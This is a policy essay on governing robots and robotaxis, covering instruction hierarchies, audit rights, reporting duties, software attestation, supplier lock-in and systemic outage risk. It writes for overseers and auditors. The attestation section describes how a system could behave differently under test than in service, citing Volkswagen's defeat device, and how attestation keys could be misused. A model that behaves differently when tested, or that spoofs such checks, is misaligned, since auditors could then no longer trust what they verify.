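Companies already rank the people who give orders to AI systems. The first edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which sets out how its models should behave, puts the company's own rules above those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's above the user's. Instructions in quoted text or other data count only as information. Under the same ranking, a care robot would put its maker's rules first, then its owner's, then its user's. The officer's voice, heard through the robot's microphone, would count only as information.

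That ranking treats the officer and the neighbour sensibly, but it lets the care company overrule the woman in her own home. It was designed for software whose users can close the window and leave, which someone who depends on the robot to get out of bed cannot do.

**Company drafting** is fast and draws on knowledge that nobody else has, because the maker sees every failure in its fleet. It can amend a principle within days, while the UN driving rules took a decade. But the maker tends to give its own instructions the highest priority, and it can change the order of priority overnight with an update. A care company might not know that its instructions had been given lower priority until a robot ignored one.

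**Public drafting** gives a say to people who will encounter robots but never buy one. Ordinary people can produce usable text. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting principles matched the constitution that the AI company Anthropic had written for its own models. A model trained on the public version did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias.

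But people who vote for both "respect privacy" and "help the emergency services" have not decided what a robot should do when the two conflict, as they do at the woman's door. Public drafters would do better to rule on cases like hers than on general statements. They also need more time than the ministry's one-week consultation allows. The few people who depend on care robots should have their own seats among the drafters, because the majority may care little about them.

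**Market choice** lets customers pick the robot whose rules they like. It works well for manners, such as how talkative a robot is or whether it knocks, but badly for rules that protect someone else. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) showed this for cars. In one survey, about three-quarters of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but across the surveys people preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. Pedestrians do not choose the car that might hit them. The woman did not choose her robot either, because the care company did, and it may prefer a robot that puts the company's instructions before hers.

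The work can be divided to suit these strengths. Legislators should decide where police and bystanders rank among the people who give a robot orders, and list what a user can always refuse, whatever the maker or owner wants. China's proposal starts that list by requiring the user's own confirmation before intimate contact. Standards committees that include carers and police officers can settle how the robot checks who is giving an order. The maker can draft the rest if it publishes the ranking and gives notice before changing it. A care company could then compare two robots by how they handle a missed dose of medicine, and no maker could sell it a robot that opens the door to anyone who claims to be a police officer.

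## The right to audit a deployed fleet

A maker can publish how its robots rank different people's instructions, but a care company would need an audit right to find out whether the robots in its clients' flats still follow that ranking after an update. An audit right sets out who may inspect, what they may examine and when, what power they have to compel answers, and who sees the results.

Senator Markey's office sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance, followed up, and published what it learned. But a senator's letter has no legal force, and every company withheld the most useful figure, how often its staff step in. That omission can undermine a company's good answers to the other questions.

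| Arrangement | Who inspects | What | When | Power to compel | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reporting | NHTSA | Crashes | Within five days, or monthly | Federal law | NHTSA, and the public in part |
| California's permit rules | The DMV | Incidents, system failures, immobilised cars, mileage | Within 24 or 72 hours for incidents | It can restrict or suspend the permit | The DMV first |
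| UN driving texts | Approval authorities and auditors | Safety management, safety case, serious events | Before approval and during service | The authority can refuse approval | The authority |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government inspectors | Incidents with self-driving vehicles | Afterwards | They can enter premises and obtain evidence | The transport secretary |
| EU Machinery Regulation | National authorities | Logs of safety software | On a reasoned request | They can restrict sales | The authority |
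| Waymo's outside audits | TÜV SÜD, a German testing company | Policies, training and practice | By arrangement | None beyond Waymo's consent | Waymo, which announced the outcome |

### Records worth inspecting

An auditor can start with the company's incident log and check it against outside records, because the company decides what goes into the log and its monitoring can miss the events an auditor wants to find. In a November 2025 letter that NHTSA later released, the Austin school district listed 19 occasions when Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Suppose Waymo's own log for the same months held 30 such events, including 15 of the district's 19. The log would then include about 79% of the district's cases, so the estimated true total would be 30 / 0.79, or about 38. This estimate would be too low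 if both records tended to miss the same events.

An auditor also needs to know which software each robot was running at the time of an incident. Otherwise she cannot tell whether a fix failed or the robot never received it, which matters for NHTSA's inquiry into the school-bus fix. NHTSA currently relies on Waymo for this information. In a report dated 2 July 2026, Waymo told the agency that it had identified the cars covered by its construction-zone recall from its own records, which it holds because it owns every car. The school-bus recall identifies the faulty software only by its release dates.

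The auditor can use the safety case to decide which of these records to examine first. If it depends on remote staff moving a blocked car promptly nine times out of ten, she can test that against call records from the worst days.

An inspector should also see the remote staff's rosters and answer times. Waymo told Congress that it has four remote assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, according to Rallies' *Waymo Confirms No U.S. Remote Driving, Four Assistance Centers With 70 Agents*. Carrier Management (2026) reports that a substantial share of Waymo's remote staff have no US driving licence. California now sets licensing and training standards for remote staff, but its inspectors have no authority in the Philippines. The state can get round this by making access to those centres a condition of the permit.

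Command records may be the most valuable records. They list each fleet-wide command and update, with the person who gave it, the time and the robots that received it. They could settle the dispute about the Wuhan outage, for which Baidu had published no explanation by early September. If engineers stopped the cars, Baidu's servers should have recorded an order and the cars should have recorded its arrival. If the link failed, the cars should have recorded a loss of contact and no order.

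An employee with access to the server could delete the record of an awkward command. To guard against this, each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that altering one entry changes every fingerprint that follows. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to a regulator every evening, nobody can change an earlier day's entries without the regulator finding out. This does not catch a command that nobody recorded, so auditors should also compare the server's records with those on the robots.

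### Duties to report

In the United States, a standing order described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) requires 106 named companies to report a crash on a public road if the automated system was on at the time or within the 30 seconds before. For a driverless car, they have five days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed a tow, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person was hit. Lesser crashes that damage property go in a monthly report. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems, and its statute lets it order any person to file reports or answer specific questions.

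NHTSA recently stopped requiring companies to file a report for months in which they had no crashes. This saves time but makes it harder to tell a company with no crashes from one that forgot to file. The approval that lets NHTSA collect the reports ran for three years from March 2023. In a later notice, NHTSA (2026) asked for its reinstatement, which suggests that it had lapsed. American law generally protects people from penalties for ignoring a federal request for information that lacks current approval, so even a clerical lapse can weaken the duty to report.

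The order covers only crashes, which is a larger gap. Companies don't have to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, passes a stopped school bus or drives down a closed lane if it hits nothing. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 after a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Recall law imposes the main federal duty when a vehicle behaves dangerously but does not crash. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that a maker must notify the agency once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety, even if it has already repaired every vehicle. The company therefore has considerable influence over when it must notify the agency. Waymo finished updating 1,212 cars in late December 2024, after at least seven low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, and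 filed the recall the following May.

Waymo's recall papers listed eleven closed-lane incidents from autumn 2026, none of which involved a collision. Before the filing, the California DMV had described only four, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. So at least seven apparently became public only through the recall, the earliest of them about seven weeks after it happened.

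California requires more than the federal government does. Companies must give the DMV details of any incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours for serious cases marked for priority review, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The DMV also collects data on system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles driven. Police can now send a company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law. These notices are useful to an auditor because the police write them, so a company cannot leave them out of the record.

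The UN driving texts focus more on how the company is run. A maker must have a safety management system, a documented way of finding hazards, assigning responsibility and learning from failures. Sidley says the system must cover the vehicle's whole life and undergo periodic internal and external audits. After sale, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Each vehicle must also record safety data about its automated driving and protect the data against tampering. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already require companies to report data from vehicles in use.

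How much the UN audits find will depend on details that the drafters left open. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, supported the January draft but complained that it did not specify how often audits must take place, what qualifications auditors need or whether one country would recognise another's audit. The complaint is fair, since a brief visit every few years might meet the requirement. The Alliance also wants the UN's reporting thresholds to match NHTSA's, because a threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Copying NHTSA's thresholds would remove such trivial cases, but the UN's reports would then probably miss dangerous driving that hits nothing, as NHTSA's do.

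Countries that accept each other's approvals depend on each other's examiners. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when Switzerland asked about a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities, Britain replied that the paragraph applied only to the authority granting an approval.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, without deciding who was to blame. The country's air and rail accident investigators work the same way. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information. Under plans the government announced in 2025, the whole scheme would take effect in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors' powers are still untried.

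The main records on humanoids in Europe will be those required by the EU Machinery Regulation. Besides the five-year log of safety software versions, the regulation requires machines whose safety functions depend on software to keep data about safety-related decisions for a year. National authorities can demand these logs, but only to check that the machine complies with the law. The regulation gives no such right to a care company or an injured client.

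### Passing an audit before a blackout

Waymo (2025) announced in November that it was the first autonomous driving company to complete outside audits of its remote assistance and its safety case programme. TÜV SÜD's auditors worked for several months, interviewed staff and spent several days watching remote assistance in operation. They found that the service followed a best-practice document from AVSC, an industry consortium. A few weeks later, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stood at junctions waiting for remote staff to answer.

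TÜV SÜD also reviewed Waymo's work with emergency services, and Waymo (2024) announced the favourable result in December 2024. In June 2025, the company's hotline failed San Francisco's dispatchers during an emergency.

Neither failure shows that the auditors got their facts wrong. Staff can follow good procedures for answering one car's question and still be unable to answer hundreds at once. Waymo did not mention staff numbers or answer times under heavy demand when it announced the remote assistance audit. But the danger was already known, because an earlier power cut in Austin had produced similar scenes, as The Tech Portal noted after the blackout.

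The standard used in an audit also matters. Francesca Favarò, Waymo's head of safety best practices, said in the 2024 announcement that the company had spent years contributing to the industry's best practices. It makes sense for experienced companies to contribute to such documents, but an audit based on them partly relies on the industry's own view of what is enough.

Auditors could test capacity directly by having 200 parked cars send test questions at the same moment one evening, without warning the company. If 70 agents each took a minute per question, the last car would have its answer in about three minutes. A wait of 20 minutes would reveal a staffing or queueing problem before a blackout did. The auditors would need to repeat the drill as the fleet grew, since the number of cars in Waymo's recalls rose by almost half in the year after the audit.

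Koopman makes a related criticism in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. He wants "ongoing independent oversight that what is happening on the ground matches those claims", which a single audit cannot provide.

### Checking which software is running

Suppose an examiner has approved one version of a robot's software. She now wants to know whether the robots at work are running that version. She could visit them, but if 1% of a large fleet ran something else, she would need to inspect about 300 robots chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding one. Device attestation, in which a robot's hardware vouches for the software it started, lets her check every robot from her office:

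1. The examiner computes a fingerprint of each program she approved.
2. When a robot starts, a small piece of code fixed in its hardware takes a fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the robot's main model.
3. A security chip combines the fingerprints into a running total. If H is the function that produces fingerprints, each step is: new total = H(old total, next fingerprint). Software can add to the total but cannot reset it without restarting the robot.
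4. The examiner sends the robot a random number.
5. The chip signs the number together with the total, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
6. The examiner checks the signature and compares the total with the one she calculated from the approved programs.

The random number prevents a robot from replaying an earlier answer. If anyone has changed even one digit of a program, the totals will not match.

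The method depends on who certifies the chips' keys. A maker that issues all the keys could keep some on a server and use them to answer on behalf of robots that run different software. An independent chip company should therefore certify the keys, or the auditor should register them while the robots are in front of her.

The total also covers only what the robot measured. Waymo's flood restrictions, for example, were changes to maps and weather controls, which a fingerprint of the driving software alone would not reveal. Auditors also need fingerprints of maps, limits and written principles. If a robot does part of its reasoning on the maker's servers, auditors need to check those servers too, because the program that decides what the robot does next may run there instead of on the robot.

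An auditor can identify a learned model by its fingerprint but can't tell from it how the model will behave. A maker could change a few of the model's millions or billions of numbers and alter the robot's response to school buses, or change many with hardly any effect on the driving. Either change would produce a different fingerprint, so the auditor would have to test the model again to find out whether its driving had changed. If the maker updates the fleet every month, she has twelve models a year to test, so she needs a standard set of simulated scenes that she can run overnight on each one.

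A robot can pass thorough tests and still behave differently in service. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. The test car and the customer's car ran the same program, so comparing their software fingerprints would have shown no difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, in work published in 2014, and the company admitted the deception the next year. A learned model might behave differently on a test track without anyone intending it, because a track doesn't look much like a street. Auditors should therefore compare each version's test results with its record in service.

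### Secrets, privacy and the auditor's fee

Makers have reasonable objections to opening all this to everyone. A safety case reveals years of engineering choices, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that each extra reader creates another chance of a leak. It also worries that American plaintiffs could obtain a company's internal safety analyses and use them in court. That could harm safety as well as profits, because engineers who expect a lawyer to read their doubts may stop writing them down. Britain partly addresses this by separating investigation from blame.

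Companies also claim secrecy for things that have little to do with design. On 9 January 2026 Waymo asserted that its data on stopped cars in the blackout were confidential. Three weeks later it voluntarily gave the state the total number of long stops, but insisted that this did not waive its claims over the same kind of data in its quarterly reports. A rival could learn almost nothing about how the software works from a count of stops. The rate at which staff help the cars is more sensitive, since a rival could use it to estimate the cost of a ride, but the public's interest in knowing whether the staff can cope seems stronger. The Alliance itself suggests a workable division, in which reviewers sign confidentiality agreements and the public gets redacted versions. Counts of incidents, stops and requests for help should stay in the public version.

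Privacy is a harder problem. The Alliance points out that the UN draft would give "authorized entities" access to a vehicle's recorded data without saying who they are or what legal process they must follow. A care robot's cameras may record a woman being washed. An auditor can check which software the robot ran, who stopped it and how long help took without seeing any images. In the rare case where an injury can be understood only from video, the auditor should ask permission from the woman or whoever legally decides for her. The law should also forbid the police from using audits to get data that would otherwise require a warrant.

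Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit can replace them. In a study published in 2013, economists led by Esther Duflo examined this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Smokestack pollution is easier to measure than a robot's judgement, but regulators could still copy the arrangement by charging robot makers a fee and choosing the auditors themselves.

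### Who should do the auditing

Regulators should have the widest access because they can compel answers and compare companies. If one maker's robots misread police hand signals, a regulator can ask every other maker to check for the same fault without naming the first. Their weakness is a lack of expertise. The Alliance claims that no country's authorities yet have the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN text envisages. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but it may still be true, and it is a reason to spend the audit fees on specialists.

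San Francisco's records of the blackout show that emergency workers moved Waymo cars at least twice as often as the company reported. A city that opposes robotaxis may be quick to blame them, so its records need checking too. If the operator gave the city the time, place and length of every long stop within its borders, each side could correct the other's count. The city would not need the driving software for this.

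The discoveries at Volkswagen and Unitree suggest that independent researchers are the most likely to look where nobody asked them to. They need a legal promise that makers will not sue them for testing robots they own. In return, they should give a maker time to fix a security flaw before publishing it, because attackers could use the description to exploit it. Researchers cannot replace a regulator, because someone who buys one robot learns little about the commands a maker sends to the other 10,000.

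Customers can get an audit right soonest, because they need only a contract clause. The care company could require its supplier to let it check each robot's software every night, keep a copy of the command records and send in an outside auditor once a year. If an audit costs $100,000, a company with 500 robots would pay $200 per robot, but companies that together lease 200,000 robots could share the same audit for 50 cents per robot. But the clause is worth little if the supplier refuses to honour it and the company cannot manage without the robots.

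## Subscriptions and dependence on a single supplier

Many customers can't leave a supplier that breaks an audit clause, because their robots would stop working without that supplier. This single-supplier dependence can arise in five ways, some of which a customer notices at once and others only after months.

| What the customer depends on | What happens if the maker withdraws it | When the customer notices |
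|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The robot stops, though nothing in it has broken | When the paid period ends, or immediately after a suspension |
| The maker's servers | The robot loses whatever it does there, such as speech or planning | Within seconds |
| Updates | The robot works, but its faults and security holes remain | After weeks or months |
| Parts and repair | The robot works until something breaks that only the maker can fix | At the first such breakdown |
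| Data the robot has gathered | A replacement has to learn the building from scratch | When changing supplier |

A privately owned Tesla Cybercab depends on Tesla for everything in the table, while a vacuum cleaner with no network connection depends on its maker only for parts.

### The terms for a private Cybercab

On 13 November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, for their own use. The car costs $29,990 before tax, plus $299 a month for the driving software, connectivity, towing and some maintenance. It "will not operate without an active Autonomy Subscription", according to the agreement quoted in *Tesla Cybercab now on sale for personal use in the US* (2026). TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) notes that someone who cancels the driving software on an ordinary Tesla can still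 drive it manually. A Cybercab owner can only move the car at 2 mph using the touchscreen, and not on public roads.

Five years of use would cost about $47,600 before charging and insurance. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the monthly fee too high and suggested about $115, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached* (2026). That fee would cut the five-year total to about $36,800. But Tesla can raise the fee with 30 days' notice, and owners accept any change in the rules by continuing to use the service.

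Tesla can also stop the car without ending the subscription. It decides where the car may drive, and can shrink that area or exclude certain roads and weather at any time. It can locate, restrict or take control of the car remotely, or revoke the owner's access altogether, according to *Possedere Tesla Cybercab sarà un'impresa* (2026). Three "strikeouts" for improper or unsafe use bring a week's suspension with no refund, so the owner loses the use of the car as well as about $70 of the subscription.

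Only Tesla or a provider it authorises may tint the windows, wrap the body or change the wheels, and owners may not alter the software. *Машина за $30 тысяч, которую нельзя даже затонировать* (2026) reports that if the car drives itself to a service centre and Tesla finds a fault outside the warranty, the owner has two hours to approve the repair before Tesla sends the car back unrepaired. The article adds that Tesla collects data including the car's location and images from inside and outside it, and keeps these for 30 days by default.

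Muller (2026) obtained the Cybercab's sale agreements and reports in *Tesla's Cybercab* that an owner who sells the car without Tesla's permission owes at least $50,000, and that Tesla can disable the car remotely. Owners generally can't lend the car unless they ride along. They also can't use it for paid rides or deliveries without authorisation, although Musk first presented the Cybercab in 2024 as a car that would earn money while its owner slept. Tesla can buy the car back at any time, at a market value it calculates itself. A Tesla executive has suggested that private Cybercabs might join the company's ride service in the second quarter of 2027. If they earned well there, Tesla could buy them back just as they became valuable.

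These terms matter more after the purchase than before it. Suppose the car is worth $900 a month to a buyer, and its price comes to $500 a month over the five years she plans to keep it. Before buying, she would accept a subscription of up to $400 a month. Once she has bought the car, if she can't sell it, she has no way to recover the price, so she is better off paying any subscription up to $900 than leaving the car in the garage.

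Only a cap on the fee, or another company's software that could drive the car, would protect an owner from a price rise. Being free to resell the car would not, because the next owner would face the same fee and offer less for it. Resale helps an owner whose life changes, for instance one who moves to a city without the service. For now Tesla wants new customers, and a sharp rise would put them off. It will have less reason to avoid one once it has sold most of the cars it expects to sell.

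On 3 December Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month but had not finished the software an owner needs to rescue a stuck car (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*). NHTSA is still examining how Tesla certified a car without pedals as legal. Tesla describes the early deliveries as a small trial of how ownership works once cars leave its direct control (Potter, *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*), but on these terms it would keep most of that control.

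Buyers should keep their own copies of whatever they sign. Electrek found that Tesla had altered the purchase agreements for its Full Self-Driving software that were stored in customers' accounts, adding the word "supervised" to contracts signed between 2016 and early 2024. Some owners could no longer open the originals.

### Two suppliers that ran out of money

Embodied, a Californian company, sold Moxie, a $799 robot that talked with children to teach them social skills. In December 2024 an expected funding round fell through, and the company announced that it could not afford to stay in business, according to Gizmodo's *Moxie's $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die*. Moxie depended on Embodied's servers, so it would stop working "within days". International Business Times' *Children Forced To Bid Farewell To Beloved AI Robot Friend* reports that only people who had bought one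 in the previous 30 days would get a refund.

Years earlier, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* had reported that 90% of the processing took place on the robot itself. That share turned out to be a poor measure of the robot's dependence on its supplier, because a talking robot that can't hold a conversation is useless even if its motors and cameras still work.

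Former technical staff then wrote OpenMoxie, a program that lets a computer in the owner's home replace the company's servers. OSNews quotes Embodied's Paolo Pirjanian describing it as a way to keep the robot's basic functions and let owners develop new ones. But each robot first needed a final over-the-air update, and Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned that the servers would close by 30 January. A robot left switched off until after the servers closed would have missed the update.

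So owners got several weeks instead of several days, and after that only those able to run a home server could restore the robot. They also needed their own account with OpenAI, whose language model supplied the conversation, so they now depended directly on a different supplier. The rescue is an encouraging example of what is technically possible, but customers can't count on it because it depended on the goodwill of people who had just lost their jobs.

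iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and passed to Shenzhen Picea Robotics, its main manufacturer and largest creditor, as The Body Problem's *Designed In* recounts. The company told customers that the app and support would continue. Even without them, a Roomba will clean when somebody presses its button, though it loses its schedules and remote control. Nobody had to restore anything, because a buyer wanted the business.

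In this case the customers' problem was their data. iRobot, an American company, had stored detailed maps of homes on its servers since 2018, and those maps now belong to a Chinese manufacturer that Roomba owners never chose. A sale can therefore change who holds customers' home maps even if every robot keeps running.

### Three disputes with healthy suppliers

Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci robot, which surgeons steer from a console. Each detachable instrument contains a chip that counts uses, and after a set number, traditionally ten for many of them, the robot rejects the instrument. The robot still works once the hospital fits a new one. Independent companies offered to inspect used instruments and reset the counters for less than the price of new ones. Intuitive objected that its contracts did not allow this.

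One of those companies, Surgical Instrument Service, sued Intuitive under competition law. In January 2025 a federal judge in California ended the trial in Intuitive's favour, ruling that Surgical Instrument Service had not proved its case, and it appealed. Intuitive has a real safety argument for limiting uses, since the cables in an instrument wear and a surgeon can't see how worn they are. But in 2020 Intuitive raised the limits on many instruments to between 12 and 18 uses. Raising a limit from 10 to 15 cuts the instrument cost of each operation by a third if the price stays the same. The old limits evidently left a wide margin, and hospitals could not find out how wide without Intuitive's test data.

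A dealer reportedly locked John Deere machines after they were stolen from Ukraine, but farmers' complaints against the company are about repair. Owners can replace many parts themselves, but some repairs need diagnostic software that only authorised dealers have in full, so a tractor with a minor electronic fault may stand idle at harvest until a technician comes. The Federal Trade Commission and two states sued Deere over this in January 2025. Deere rejects the accusation, and that July it began selling farmers a repair tool for $195 a year per machine. This shows that it could have offered more help earlier, whatever the courts decide.

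The most serious allegations concern trains made by the Polish company Newag. In 2022 a regional railway in south-west Poland sent some of them to an independent workshop, SPS, for major servicing. Afterwards they would not start, though the workshop could find nothing wrong. SPS hired members of a hacking group called Dragon Sector, who examined the trains' onboard computers and got them running again after some had stood idle for months. The hackers reported that the software locked a train if it stood still for too long, and that some versions also locked it if its satellite position matched a rival's workshop.

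Newag denies writing such locks and has sued SPS and the hackers. If the hackers are right, the list of locations is hard to explain as a safety measure, because a train's position shows who repaired it but not how well. The railway could not tell any of this from its contract, and only people who could read the code found an explanation.

### When makers' reasons hold

Makers have good reasons to keep some control. Fitting different wheels can change how far a car travels per turn of the wheel, so the distance its software calculates from wheel turns can be wrong. A robot with altered software can hurt people who never agreed to the change. An unpatched security hole in one robot can help an intruder attack others nearby, and California already forbids a privately owned self-driving car from driving itself until it has the latest safety update. The maker's control seems justified for software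 that moves a heavy machine among the public, as long as somebody independent can check how the maker uses that control.

Safety doesn't justify the resale ban. A second owner would need the same subscription, get the same updates and drive in the same area as the first. Teslarati suggests that the ban keeps cars inside Tesla's service network, but the subscription already does that. Tesla has used similar clauses to stop buyers reselling scarce models at a profit. InsideEVs' *Tesla Cybertruck $50,000 Anti-Flipping Clause Is Gone Again* describes how Tesla added such a clause for its pickup truck in November 2023, removed it within days, brought it back a month later and then dropped it again. Preventing quick resale is a reasonable aim for a few months, but it doesn't justify a ban without an end date.

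Liability would better justify makers' control if they accepted more of it. A company that answers for every crash can fairly insist on controlling the software, the repairs and the driving area. But Tesla requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance even though its software does all the driving, and Muller notes that nobody yet knows how the costs of a crash would be divided. Owners also pay traffic fines, and can only send Tesla evidence and ask for reimbursement. A maker that wants the owner to carry the risk should give the owner more control.

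A maker can reasonably stop supporting an old robot eventually, because testing every update on ten old models costs money that a small company may not have. But that cost doesn't justify preventing customers from paying someone else to support the robot.

### Remedies

**Offline operation** protects a customer against the loss of servers and against subscription checks that run on them. Cobot (2026) advertises that Proxie, its robot for moving carts in hospitals and factories, carries out its core tasks without a cloud connection. But Amazon's cloud runs the features that find new work for the robots and show staff what the fleet is doing. Without it, a hospital's robots might finish their current jobs and then wait. The Body Problem reports that Matic, a Californian company, goes further, with home robots that do all their seeing, mapping and planning on board.

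The cheapest test is for the customer to disconnect the robots from the supplier's network for a week before signing. Some subscriptions need to check in only once a month, so a care company should also set the robots' clocks forward by more than a month and restart them while they are offline. A care robot must at least still lift, lower and charge, because without the lift some users could not get out of bed. Some would also be sad to lose conversation for a week, but that is less serious.

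Offline robots also miss updates, which is sometimes an advantage. The Body Problem imagines a warehouse company whose 300 robots receive an update. They then grasp objects better in the maker's tests but move 12% more slowly in certain aisles. Someone who compared the company's records of job times from the weeks before and after would probably notice the slowdown, so the essay seems too gloomy when it argues that the company has no practical way to check such an update. But the company can't predict the slowdown, so it needs the right to try an update on ten robots first and to go back to the old version if the results are bad.

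Under **software escrow**, the maker leaves a copy of its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to customers if the maker fails or stops providing support. This would have suited Moxie's owners, but the code alone is not enough. Customers also need the trained models, the tools that build the software and a way to make the robots accept the result. A robot that checks signatures will reject even an exact copy of its software if nobody can sign it. The deposit should include a signing key, or the maker should prepare a last update that makes the robots accept the customer's key as well as the maker's.

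A court may refuse to enforce a clause that releases the escrow deposit merely because the maker has filed for bankruptcy, so a safer trigger is an event the customer can observe, such as servers that have not answered for 72 hours. Each software update makes the deposit out of date, so once a year the escrow company should build the software from what it holds, install it on a spare robot and check whether the robot works.

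Someone then has to maintain the software released from escrow. If that took four engineers at $200,000 a year each, a company with 500 robots would pay $1,600 per robot a year, while ten such companies sharing the team would pay $160. Escrow is therefore worth much more to customers who have agreed in advance to act together. A family with one robot gets almost nothing from it unless volunteers maintain the software.

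**Repair and data rights** come partly from law. Since 2024, Colorado has required makers of farm equipment to give owners repair tools and information. The European Union's repair directive covers goods such as washing machines and phones, but not humanoids. A care company has to get the equivalent by contract, including manuals, diagnostic software and a price list for parts that holds for the robot's working life. The maker can reasonably require anyone who repairs lifting arms to pass an examination and test each arm under load afterwards, but it should let other businesses qualify.

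The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products access to the data their use generates and lets them pass it on to another company. This matters when changing suppliers, because a new robot has to learn each home. If a technician needed three hours to teach a replacement the layout and lifting routine of each flat, 500 flats would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one person's work. However, the Act does not generally cover what a maker infers from the raw data, which may include the lifting routine. A contract should name the files to be handed over, their format and the date by which the old maker must delete its copy.

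**Notice before shutdown** should last as long as the customer needs to find a replacement. A care company that can replace 20 robots a week needs 25 weeks to replace 500. Embodied's customers first heard that they had only days before shutdown. A bankrupt company can't keep a promise of six months' notice if it has no money for servers, so the money has to be set aside earlier. At an assumed $10 per robot per month, six months of hosting for 500 robots would cost $30,000, which the maker could deposit when the contract begins.

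Customers need a refund as well as notice when a supplier cancels a subscription. In Ireland, Tesla promises 14 days' notice if it cancels its supervised driving software when the customer is not at fault, and it refunds the unused part of the month. A Cybercab owner gets no refund for a part month, even if Tesla cuts off access, according to TechSpot. The Irish customer can also still drive the car by hand, whereas the Cybercab has no steering wheel.

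**Exit terms** determine what the customer gets back. When Tesla sold a limited edition of its Model S and Model X in 2026, it barred buyers from reselling for a year. Anyone forced to sell could offer the car back to Tesla for the original price less 25 cents a mile and an allowance for wear and repairs, according to Electrek. By that formula, Tesla would pay about $27,000 for a Cybercab with 12,000 miles on it, before deducting for wear and repairs. The Cybercab terms instead let Tesla choose when to buy the car back and at what price.

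A fair contract would reverse this. The owner could make Tesla buy the car back at the formula price if it raised the fee by more than inflation, removed her neighbourhood from the driving area or stopped the service. Tesla could still change its terms, but it would have to pay for the cars that the change made useless. The care company should ask for the same right over its 500 robots before it signs, while it can still buy from another supplier.

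## When one supplier's failure disrupts an essential service

A care company can bargain over its own 500 robots, but it has no say over how many other care companies choose the same maker. If most of them do, one outage could leave a whole region's clients without help in the same week, and every company would be ringing the same few temporary carers. This is a systemic risk, the possibility that one failure disrupts an essential service across a whole area. It exists when four conditions hold together:

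1. Robots that depend on one supplier do a large share of the work in some place.
2. A shared cause can stop most of those robots at about the same time.
3. No substitute can take over before the users come to harm.
4. The harm spreads to people who do not use the robots.

A maker of robot lawn mowers could meet the first two conditions in every suburb in the country without hurting anyone, because mowing can be delayed.

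### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent customers around the world a faulty update to Falcon, its software for protecting computers from intruders. Windows machines that installed it crashed and could not restart properly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many of the crashed computers could not start up to download a repair, so staff had to fix them by hand.

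The CrowdStrike Falcon update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). It still disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks worldwide, because many organisations that run critical services used Falcon. The danger to a service therefore depends on the supplier's share of the machines that service needs, rather than its share of all machines.

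The harm also depended on how quickly each customer could recover. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, affecting 1.3 million passengers, while other US airlines with the same fault recovered much sooner. Delta's software for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes. A care company hit by a similar update would find it harder to recover than an airline, because its broken machines would be in hundreds of separate flats.

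### Four services

None of the four services below meets all the conditions today.

| Service | Large share | Shared cause | No quick substitute | Harm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Not yet | Yes | No, human drivers remain | Yes, when stopped cars block roads |
| Hospital delivery robots | Perhaps in single hospitals | Yes | Only where porters have gone | Yes, to patients waiting for medicines |
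| Home care | No | Yes | Yes, carers are scarce | Yes, to hospitals and relatives |
| Farm machinery | Yes, in the United States | Partly | Yes, at harvest | Slowly, through food prices |

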